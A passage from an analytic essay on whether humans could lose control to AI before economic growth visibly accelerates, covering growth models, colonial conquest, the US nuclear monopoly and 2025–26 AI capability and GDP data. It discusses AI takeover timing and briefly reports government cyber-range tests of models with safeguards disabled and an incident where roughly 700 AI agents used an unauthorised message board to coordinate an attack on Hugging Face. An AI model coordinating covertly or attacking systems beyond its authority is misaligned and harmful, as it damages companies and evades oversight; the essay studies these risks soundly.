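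The default results are much too high to take literally. They include 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, compared with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding the research and investor obstacles lowers this only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the difference. GATE omits two things that would slow growth, the time companies take to adopt new technology and the robots they would need for manual work, but it also omits general productivity gains, which would raise growth.

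Their notes also describe a limitation that matters more to the dispute about control than these errors do. GATE can't represent AI that improves itself rapidly while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. For software to become hundreds of times more efficient within a year, the model's whole economy would have to grow at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. GATE's assumptions therefore rule out Kokotajlo's "sonic boom" and the main sequence of events in *AI 2027*. The model is useful evidence about how much growth widespread automation would cause, but not about whether AI research could advance far faster than the economy.

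### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper models the American economy up to 2030 and assumes 2% annual growth without AI. In the model, AI does only cognitive work, σ is 0.5, displaced workers have to look for other jobs, and companies can add capital only at a rising cost.

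The inputs include separate figures for capability and use. The share of tasks that AI does is the share it *can* affect multiplied by the fraction of that work companies use it for. The mid-2026 values are 14% and 10%, which implies that AI was doing about 1.4% of all tasks.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
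| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | more than double |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The unemployment rate among cognitive workers would be nearly 18%, so people would notice effects beyond the growth figures. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, too little to distinguish confidently from noise.

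Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. They say that the small effects on the labour market so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay small or that something extreme has just begun. For the same reason, GDP through 2027 is a poor guide to which scenario will follow, even if no laboratory hides its progress and no AI schemes.

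The model's equations also cover a case the paper doesn't present. Suppose AI could do all cognitive work, about 62% of tasks in the model, but companies used it for only 5% of that work. Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly the labour share of income × the share of tasks AI can affect × the share of those tasks it is used for × the gain where it is used. With the gain from the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.62 × 0.05 × 0.8, or about 1.5%. Once more capital and automation are included, GDP would be a little under 4% higher. Spread over five years, AI that could do all cognitive work would then add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

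These figures also cover only the United States. If the country made up a quarter of the world economy and the rest kept growing at 3%, growth of 15.4% there would put world growth at about 6%, still short of Kokotajlo's 9%. Other countries would probably use AI too, so 6% is better treated as a lower bound than a forecast.

Growth isn't higher still partly because Korinek and colleagues give AI a small role in research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back and ideas take a long time to build up. They say this is likely to be an underestimate. In the model, new ideas don't make AI better, so any gains from AI improving AI have to be included in the productivity assumptions. Like GATE, the model can't show AI research taking off before the economy does, though for the opposite reason.

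### Very capable AI with growth of 4 to 5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but still expect fairly moderate growth. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

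They start from a standard textbook growth model, in which output depends on labour and capital. Adding more machines to a fixed workforce normally brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can replace the workers too, that limit weakens or disappears, and seemingly innocuous assumptions are enough to make growth explode. So their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth isn't about theory. It is about whether five assumptions will all hold in practice:

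- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, rather than on messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research well enough to make technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This comparison is a useful check on casual predictions, but it doesn't show that such growth can't happen, and it is less useful for judging a boom that lasts only a few years. Moll and Imas have also bet that American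 GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. They could easily win even if growth reached 9% or 10%.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives a reason to doubt that anyone will buy the extra output. Large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment and leave a smaller consumer market. AI companies might then earn too little to pay for further innovation. This bottleneck would hold back AI for ordinary customers more than military AI, since governments can pay for weapons out of taxes.

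Some economists expect even less. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in their work on production bottlenecks ("weak links"), put output only 4% higher by 2040. An explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones also helped develop the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, and in the extreme one GDP could be 32% higher by 2030. That scenario assumes rapid automation rather than predicting it, so the two results are compatible. They show that we can conclude little from growth theory without specifying how quickly AI takes over tasks.

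If Moll and Imas are right and growth stays at 4 to 5% for 15 years, any takeover in those years would come before growth of 9% or 30%, simply because growth wouldn't have reached those rates. This doesn't make a takeover any more likely, but anyone relying on 9% growth as a warning sign would get no warning in that period, whether AI was safe or not. A threshold just above 5% would be more sensitive, but growth of 4 to 5% might not reach that either.

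### Could AI automate 30% of tasks before growth speeds up?

Kokotajlo suggested, as an illustration, that AI might have to automate about 30% of tasks before world growth sped up. The models give little support for that figure if it means tasks that AI actually does and if the automation takes only a few years. With GATE's default settings, growth is above 20% when AI does 30% of tasks, and with the added obstacles it is 12% when AI does 40%. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American growth is 15.4% when AI does 30% of tasks, and in their substantial scenario it is 5.4% when AI does 12%.

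The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports the same conclusion. Automating 30% of tasks raises output by at least 43% if AI keeps pace and displaced workers move to other tasks. If that automation took three years, it would add almost 13 percentage points to yearly growth. If it took ten years, it would add between three and four. People would notice either increase. The addition would be close to one point only if the automation took about 30 years, which would require far slower AI progress than either side of this debate expects.

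Kokotajlo's figure is much more plausible for what AI *can* do than for what it is actually used to do. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20% of tasks while growth is only 2.4%, and in the calculation with 5% use, AI could be capable of all cognitive work while growth is still close to normal. This distinction also helps explain the disagreement with Christiano. Growth will almost certainly have sped up if dangerous AI arrives when the economy already uses AI for a third of its work, but it may look ordinary if the economy could use AI for that much and mostly doesn't.

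Companies have strong reasons to close such a gap, so it probably won't stay very wide for decades. Kokotajlo's argument requires it to last only until somebody builds a dangerous system, which could take a year or two at the rates of progress in *AI 2027*.

### Growth models that leave out control

None of these models includes a takeover. Christiano's sum contains only amounts of output. Korinek and colleagues explicitly omit catastrophic risks and political economy. GATE has no rival states, military power or AI with aims of its own. Potlogea and Ho mention the harms of AI development only as something to weigh against the case for more investment. Moll and Imas list cyberattacks, but only as a reason for lower GDP.

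Davidson's model comes closest to including control, because it tracks what AI can do. He thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently. But according to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or aware of its own situation. Davidson says only that such milestones are plausibly correlated with what the model can predict. His 15% chance of dangerous AI before $3 trillion of output is a judgement he made separately from the simulation.

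Other economists have modelled growth and catastrophe together. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) cites work by Jones on the trade-off between growth from AI and existential risk, and a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers scenarios of both existential risk and growth. Jones studies how much risk is worth taking, and Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast to adopt AI given that risk. The answer to either question could be the same whether a catastrophe would come before or after a boom.

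In terms of the earlier inequality, the growth models mostly estimate G, the date when AI could speed up growth, and some also cover part of the deployment lag, L. They don't estimate D, the date when AI first becomes dangerous, or d, the further delay until people lose control. Working out the order of events therefore requires estimates of D and d from other sources.

This also limits what the growth paths can show. The 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario depends on companies, workers and investors still responding to prices in 2030 as they do now. If an AI or a small group had seized control in 2028, the equations would no longer describe the economy. Growth comes first in that scenario partly because Korinek and colleagues assume that no such seizure interrupts it, so citing the scenario as evidence against an early takeover would be circular.

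## What history shows about power and growth

Growth models leave out control, so people on both sides of the dispute have looked to history for evidence. They cite European conquest, the slow spread of earlier technologies and the first years of nuclear weapons.

### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo points out that European states took over much of the world before world output visibly sped up. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Historians often date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and on his chart world output doesn't really pick up until around 1850. He thinks people outside Europe had passed something like a point of no return by 1700, because they could do little to stop Europeans from becoming dominant.

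Some of the conquests were very quick. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an Inca army of about 40,000 stood nearby. He executed the emperor and took Cuzco in 1533, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Kokotajlo concludes that a conqueror can start small and grow. Most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were local people who opposed the Aztecs.

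The speed of Cortés's conquest is less informative than it looks, because the world economy was growing so slowly. On the figures Kokotajlo used, world output grew by about 0.1% a year between 1000 and 1500, so it took nearly 700 years to double. In such an economy, almost anything that takes two years will be over before growth changes. Two years is the same fraction of that doubling time as 25 days is of today's, so an AI would have to act about thirty times faster than Cortés for the comparison to hold in proportion. That speed isn't absurd for software, but it is an assumption about AI that doesn't follow from the history.

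### Was growth already unusual by 1700?

Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries was already "pretty crazy" by 1700. He used population figures and took those for Britain and Spain from the Maddison Project, which collects long-run economic estimates.

| Population growth per year | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
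| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. Christiano noted that growth at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have been about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual rough estimates are closer to 50-fold.

He then adapted the case to modern growth rates. In this version, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and a cautious observer agrees that the economy has entered a new, faster phase only at the end of the second doubling. Christiano said this wouldn't surprise him, and that if Kokotajlo thought it typical, they might not disagree at all.

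Kokotajlo answered that people at the time could have dismissed the earlier growth as noise and recovery from disasters. He imagined a modern equivalent in which a pandemic or an economic crisis holds growth back for a while. Output then doubles in seven years, and respectable economists still call it catch-up growth until about the fifth year. He still thought a wider gap between losing control and faster growth was plausible, but conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported it less than he had thought.

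I think Christiano's rescaling does more damage than this concession suggests.

A doubling in 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, and a doubling in seven means 10.4%, above the 9% that Kokotajlo had in mind. In the rescaled case, people could lose control before they agree that growth has changed, but it would already have changed. Kokotajlo's own world figures support this. They show output growing by about 0.27% a year from 1500 to 1700, 2.6 times the rate of the previous five centuries. Multiplying today's 3% growth by 2.6 gives about 8%.

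### What newer estimates show

Recent research in economic history supports Kokotajlo's argument more than this exchange did, at least for the early conquests. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre (2024), in *The Maddison Project*, reports that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820, although some places grew earlier. But its database mainly tracks income per person, so this finding leaves out the population growth that Christiano relied on. The early world figures are also sparse. According to Subwiki's *Maddison Project*, one of the database's series has figures for only four to nine countries between 1400 and 1699, at fifty-year intervals.

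Britain has much better records. The table uses figures from Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*. The figures cover England up to 1700 and Great Britain after that. The first two rows combine or convert his estimates.

| Growth per year | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1086–1270 | about 0.5% | under 0.1% | about 0.6% |
| 1500s–1650s | about 0.6% | about zero | about 0.6% |
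| 1650s–1700 | −0.04% | 0.82% | 0.78% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77% | 0.44% | 1.21% |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34% | 0.74% | 2.08% |

English output grew about as fast in the two centuries after the Norman Conquest as it did while Spain was conquering the Americas. Much of the population growth after 1500 was recovery from plague. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills 2016) puts England's population at 4.72 million in the 1300s, 3.12 million in the 1550s and 5.20 million in 1700, a net rise of only about 10% in four centuries. Christiano's first period ends in 1500, before England had recovered, which makes growth look slower before 1500 and faster afterward. He had argued that a period long enough to include both the disasters and the recovery should if anything show slower growth, but his first period doesn't include the full recovery.

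Wage data support the same reading. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, found that England had almost exactly the same population and real wages in 1630 as in 1300. If workers had become more productive, the country could have supported more people at the same wage. They estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a *decade* from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

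Cortés and Pizarro won about seventy years or more before English productivity began to rise. They came from Spain, where population growth barely changed after 1500, according to Christiano's table. His best evidence of unusual growth comes from England, which did little of the early conquering.

Population is a poor guide to when growth changed. It tracks output well only when income per person is steady, and in two periods of English history income per person rose substantially. Plague killed nearly half the population in the fourteenth century, but output per person rose by about 36%. In the late seventeenth century, population fell slightly while output grew at 0.78% a year, so population data alone would not reveal the boom. Population also responds slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage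 points a decade. Population can show that an economy supported more people over several centuries, but this argument needs dates accurate to within a few decades.

Even good output figures might have misled people at the time. Crafts and Mills put trend growth per person at 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from then until 1707, and only 0.27% from 1707 to 1822. Someone in 1750 could reasonably have concluded that the boom was over. (Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, so the exact years shouldn't carry much weight.)

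### How much did Europeans control?

The 1700 example is also weak because it claims that Europeans had already won. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that they had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. According to Arab News' summary of the book, Europeans benefited from disease in the Americas, deferred to strong states in Asia and Africa, and ruled the sea largely because local powers cared little about it. A StrategyPage review adds that Europeans mostly held small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia, while the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese built huge land empires.

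Europeans conquered much of the Americas well before their economic growth sped up, but they conquered much of Asia and Africa during or after the speedup. Britain won its first large Indian territory after the battle of Plassey in 1757, defeated China in 1842, and joined in the conquest of most of Africa after 1880. By then its output was growing faster than before, and in the later wars it had industrial weapons. The idea that 1700 was a point of no return is also hard to reconcile with Japan, which kept its independence and had caught up with the European powers militarily by the early twentieth century.

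Disease contributed to the Spanish victories in the Americas. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, as Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* notes, and an epidemic set off the Inca civil war that Pizarro exploited. Readers of Kokotajlo's earlier essay on the conquistadors objected that disease, rather than technology or cunning, explained the victories. Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. But a state that loses most of its people can also lose its chain of command and its harvests, so its power may fall much more than its population. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading several histories.

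His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease. Kokotajlo says he guessed that a third such conqueror must exist and then found one, which is a better test than collecting only famous names. But he was still selecting for success, so his cases show that small forces can take over large regions, not how often they do. Other attempts failed. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in the early 1520s, and only four men survived the main Spanish expedition to Florida in 1528.

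The conquests of the Americas therefore support only the possibility that control is lost before growth rises measurably. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the ships, steel and alliances that won Mexico had little to do with the steam engines that later sped up growth, but AI's dangerous and useful abilities may come from the same models. Kokotajlo wasn't sure which modern technologies correspond to the historical ones. He suggested that computers and the internet might correspond to ships and navigation, and AI to the steam engine.

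### Why useful technology spreads slowly

Steam, electricity and computers are better evidence about the deployment lag. All of them worked for decades before they did much for productivity.

| Technology | Starting point | Clear effect on productivity | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830, with a peak in 1850–70 | 0.4 points a year in Britain at the peak |
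| Electricity | New York's first power station, 1882 | 1920s | 5 points a year in American manufacturing, about half of it linked to electric motors |
| Computers | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | About 1.5 points a year in the United States, only partly due to computers |

Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Early engines burned a lot of coal and mostly pumped water out of mines, and the large gains came only with railways and better engines. This kind of accounting may miss part of steam's effect. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, as coal replaced energy from forests and fields.

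The economist Paul David explained the delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts running through the building, so owners packed machines around the shafts, often on several floors. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The bigger savings came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could lay out a single-storey factory around the flow of materials. This required a new building, which owners had little reason to pay for while their old factories still made money. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only a little over half by the early 1920s.

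David wrote partly in response to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by about 2.8% a year in the quarter-century before 1973 but by only about 1.5% a year over the next two decades, while companies bought more and more computers. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. Productivity growth then returned to nearly 3% a year for about ten years from 1995.

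Some of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) describe a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips and later rises. Official statistics understate productivity at first and then overstate its growth. Suppose a company with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning the business around computers. Its measured output falls by 5%, because the national accounts don't count most of the redesign as investment. When the five return and the new methods raise output to 10% above its old level, statisticians record a jump of about 16%.

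In the earlier inequality, David's lag makes L longer, because the economy doesn't produce more until owners rebuild their factories. The J-curve makes s longer, because the economy is creating valuable investments that the figures leave out.

The hidden part has been modest so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for investment connected with computers, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level by the end of 2004. If all of that had built up in twenty years, it would come to about half a percentage point a year. To make true growth of 5.5% look like 3% for two years, companies would have to raise their unmeasured investment by about 5% of GDP, or roughly $1.5 trillion a year in the United States by the end. A J-curve could therefore hide the start of an AI boom, but it is unlikely to hide growth of 9%. (Whether AI is following such a curve now depends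 on more recent measurements.)

These cases give Kokotajlo good reason to expect some deployment lag, though not necessarily decades. The lags in the table get shorter, from at least 60 years for steam to about 40 for electricity and 25 for computers. But that trend depends on the starting dates. If we count from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, the lag for computers is about 50 years. Still, AI needs less new equipment in offices than electricity needed in factories, and it can help companies reorganise. Robots and laboratories will probably take longer.

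A technology can have early military uses even if it takes a long time to raise productivity. The steam warship *Nemesis* helped Britain defeat China in the war of 1839–42, when steam was adding only about half as much to productivity growth as it would at its peak. A few ships could win a river battle, but raising productivity across the economy took thousands of miles of railway. British output was already growing at about 2% a year, though, so steam gave Britain this military advantage before the technology had its full economic effect, but not before growth had risen.

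None of these technologies brought a leading economy close to 9% growth. If AI resembles them, the growth criterion would probably fail for a more basic reason, because growth might never reach that threshold whether or not people keep control.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that changed the balance of power without first changing the economy. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, cost about $2 billion, roughly a quarter of 1% of American GDP over 1942–45. Even in its most expensive year, it took only about 0.4% of GDP, a share that would be about $120 billion a year today.

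An observer could not have learned anything useful about the atomic bomb from growth figures. American output grew by 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, while the bomb was a secret project, but it grew because the government was mobilising for war. Output then fell by about 12% in 1946 as the country demobilised, and in 1949 it was still about 10% below its 1945 level. Growth was therefore poor while the United States was the only country with the bomb. The first nuclear plant to supply a public grid did not open until 1954, in the Soviet Union, and nuclear power has never sped up world growth.

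The American atomic monopoly supports even the strongest version of the claim, in which power shifts before any large economic effect, but only for gaining a major military advantage. The United States didn't turn the monopoly into lasting dominance, partly because it had few bombs (about nine in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948), few aircraft that could carry them, and poor information about Soviet targets. In 1949 an American military committee concluded that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but wouldn't by itself force a surrender, and that Soviet troops could still advance into western Europe. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

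American leaders also didn't want to use the bomb that way. A few prominent people favoured threatening the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but in 1946 the government proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that Moscow rejected. American officials also had less time than they thought. In July 1949, the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had saved Soviet scientists time.

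How reassuring this is about AI depends on which of these obstacles would remain. Rivals can steal model weights more easily than they can copy a uranium plant, so a lead in AI may be shorter than America's four-year nuclear monopoly. But advanced AI might be able to plan its own use, govern a defeated country and design a better version of itself, none of which a bomb can do. American restraint also depended on the people in charge. An AI with its own aims, or a leader already trying to seize power, might not show any restraint.

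The bomb is also an extreme example. Most new weapons give a smaller lead, and rivals soon copy them. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and Germany launched a comparable ship two years later. If AI's military uses are more like the battleship than the bomb, an early lead could matter a great deal in one war without deciding who controls the future.

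## What AI could do and what the economy showed in 2025 and 2026

The atomic bomb changed the balance of power while American output was falling. People can now make a similar comparison for AI, between what AI systems could do in 2025 and 2026 and how fast the economy grew.

### Abilities that matter for power

Alexander expected hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter between states, and it is also one of the best measured. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

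By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder range, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, yet both models succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The British AI minister said the government's testers had not expected a solution until 2027.

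The test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders were trying to stop the models. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally keep the models from helping with attacks. This matters less for questions of control, because the company that owns a model, or anyone who steals it, can run it without them. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

Progress has also been faster than the institute first estimated. The institute measures how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. These rates amount to growth of about 2.8-fold and almost sixfold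 a year, respectively.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts about 1,200 agents in all, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

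AI's role in AI research is harder to measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), says AI tools already seem to be speeding up research directly. Its examples include the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and coding tools that speed up AI research. The British minister likewise said that models are now improving partly "because AI is improving AI".

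Neither statement gives a rate. Even a precise figure for how much of a laboratory's code AI writes wouldn't give one, because limited computing power also delays experiments. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year, but that gain comes from both human and AI work.

### Growth in the United States and the world

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary so much that the higher figure is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The government also raised its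 estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month.

Growth over a whole year is more informative. Even the first estimate of third-quarter growth, 3.4%, was higher than growth in any of the previous three quarters, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), by the economist James Hamilton. Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was therefore below 3.4%. Together with the other figures, this means American output was at most about 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with average annual growth of 3.1% since 1947.

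World growth is still close to 3%, and even a full year of American growth at 4.3% would raise it by less than half a percentage point.

Productivity has risen, but not unusually fast. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in American output per hour, per year |
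|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at a yearly rate | 4.9% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to about its long-run average. The current business cycle began about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI. But they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

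They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the quarter of 4.9% growth, the fastest since 2020. That quarter could be the first sign of a real change, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and growth over the whole year was ordinary.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies can invest in data centres and chips, or people can use AI to produce more. The investment adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is made whether the servers sit idle or are used to design medicines.

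The building is visible in investment data. American business investment outside housing grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4%, in software at 9.6% and in research and development at 7.5% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Rainey notes that data centres displaced some new homes, and housing investment fell by 3.3%.

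Much of the spending also went abroad. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on servers from Taiwan. American investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $7 billion of imports, so American GDP rises by only $3 billion. This is why Hamilton describes AI's net contribution to growth as "more modest" than the investment figures. GWP includes what Taiwan produced, so imports don't reduce the effect on it.

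In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to estimate the buildout's net effect on American growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade. From the start of 2025 to early 2026, these categories contributed "meaningfully" to growth, but the amount varied a lot because imports sometimes offset much of the investment. The estimate also includes some spending unrelated to AI, because the categories cover ordinary office computers and software.

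By a rough calculation, if investment in information processing equipment makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 37% a year, it adds about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. If two thirds of the equipment comes from abroad, the net addition is about 0.25 points.

The Anthropic Institute's model allows an estimate of the effect of *using* AI. In the model, AI was doing about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026. If AI raises productivity on those tasks by 35%, as in the model's modest scenario for 2030, and labour's share of income is 0.6, total productivity is higher by about 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.35, or 0.3%. Even if the whole gain had come in the past year, it would have added only 0.3 percentage points to growth. The inputs are rough, but the result fits the small effect that Carollo and colleagues describe.

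The two kinds of growth also behave differently over time. Investment adds to growth only while investment itself is rising. If AI investment goes from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, it adds up to one point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the next year, although companies are still building as much as before.

For AI investment alone to raise growth from 3% to 9%, it would have to increase by another 6% of GDP every year, going from 3% of GDP to 15% in two years. Investors would be unlikely to fund that unless they expected people to use AI on an enormous scale. So 9% growth for several years would be good evidence that AI is doing a lot of valuable work. A single year of 5% growth would not be, because a building boom could produce it before AI was very useful. Using a lower threshold for faster growth therefore gives earlier warning but raises the risk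 of a false alarm.

Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has also raised overall inflation, because demand from data centres made memory chips and other inputs more expensive. AI has therefore already affected one of the main economic statistics, though not the one that growth criteria use.

### Wide but shallow use

Surveys give very different answers about how many businesses use AI. About 18% of American firms used it at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the share has risen since. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a figure of 69%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries at about the same time. The Census Bureau counts firms that used AI in the previous two weeks. Its figure is also a share of firms, so a five-person shop counts as much as a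 bank, though larger firms are more likely to use AI.

Both figures count a firm as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found adoption to be "widespread but shallow". The executives said AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Perceived gains are often estimates of time saved, and The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some data are based on the assumption that workers use all of that time productively.

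Real gains on single tasks can also lead to smaller gains in a company's output. If AI makes a task 10% faster and the task takes up a fifth of a worker's day, the worker saves less than 2% of the day. If the work then has to wait for a manager's approval, the company may produce no more than before.

In the software industry, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A bottleneck could produce this gap. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work needed to release a program, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the other work doesn't speed up, releases rise by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%.

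Alternatively, some of the additional code may be worth little, or each release may contain more than before. The number of releases also doesn't measure economic value, since a program that nobody buys adds very little to GDP. Still, AI companies sell coding tools to people who are unusually willing to try them, so a large increase in output should probably appear first in software.

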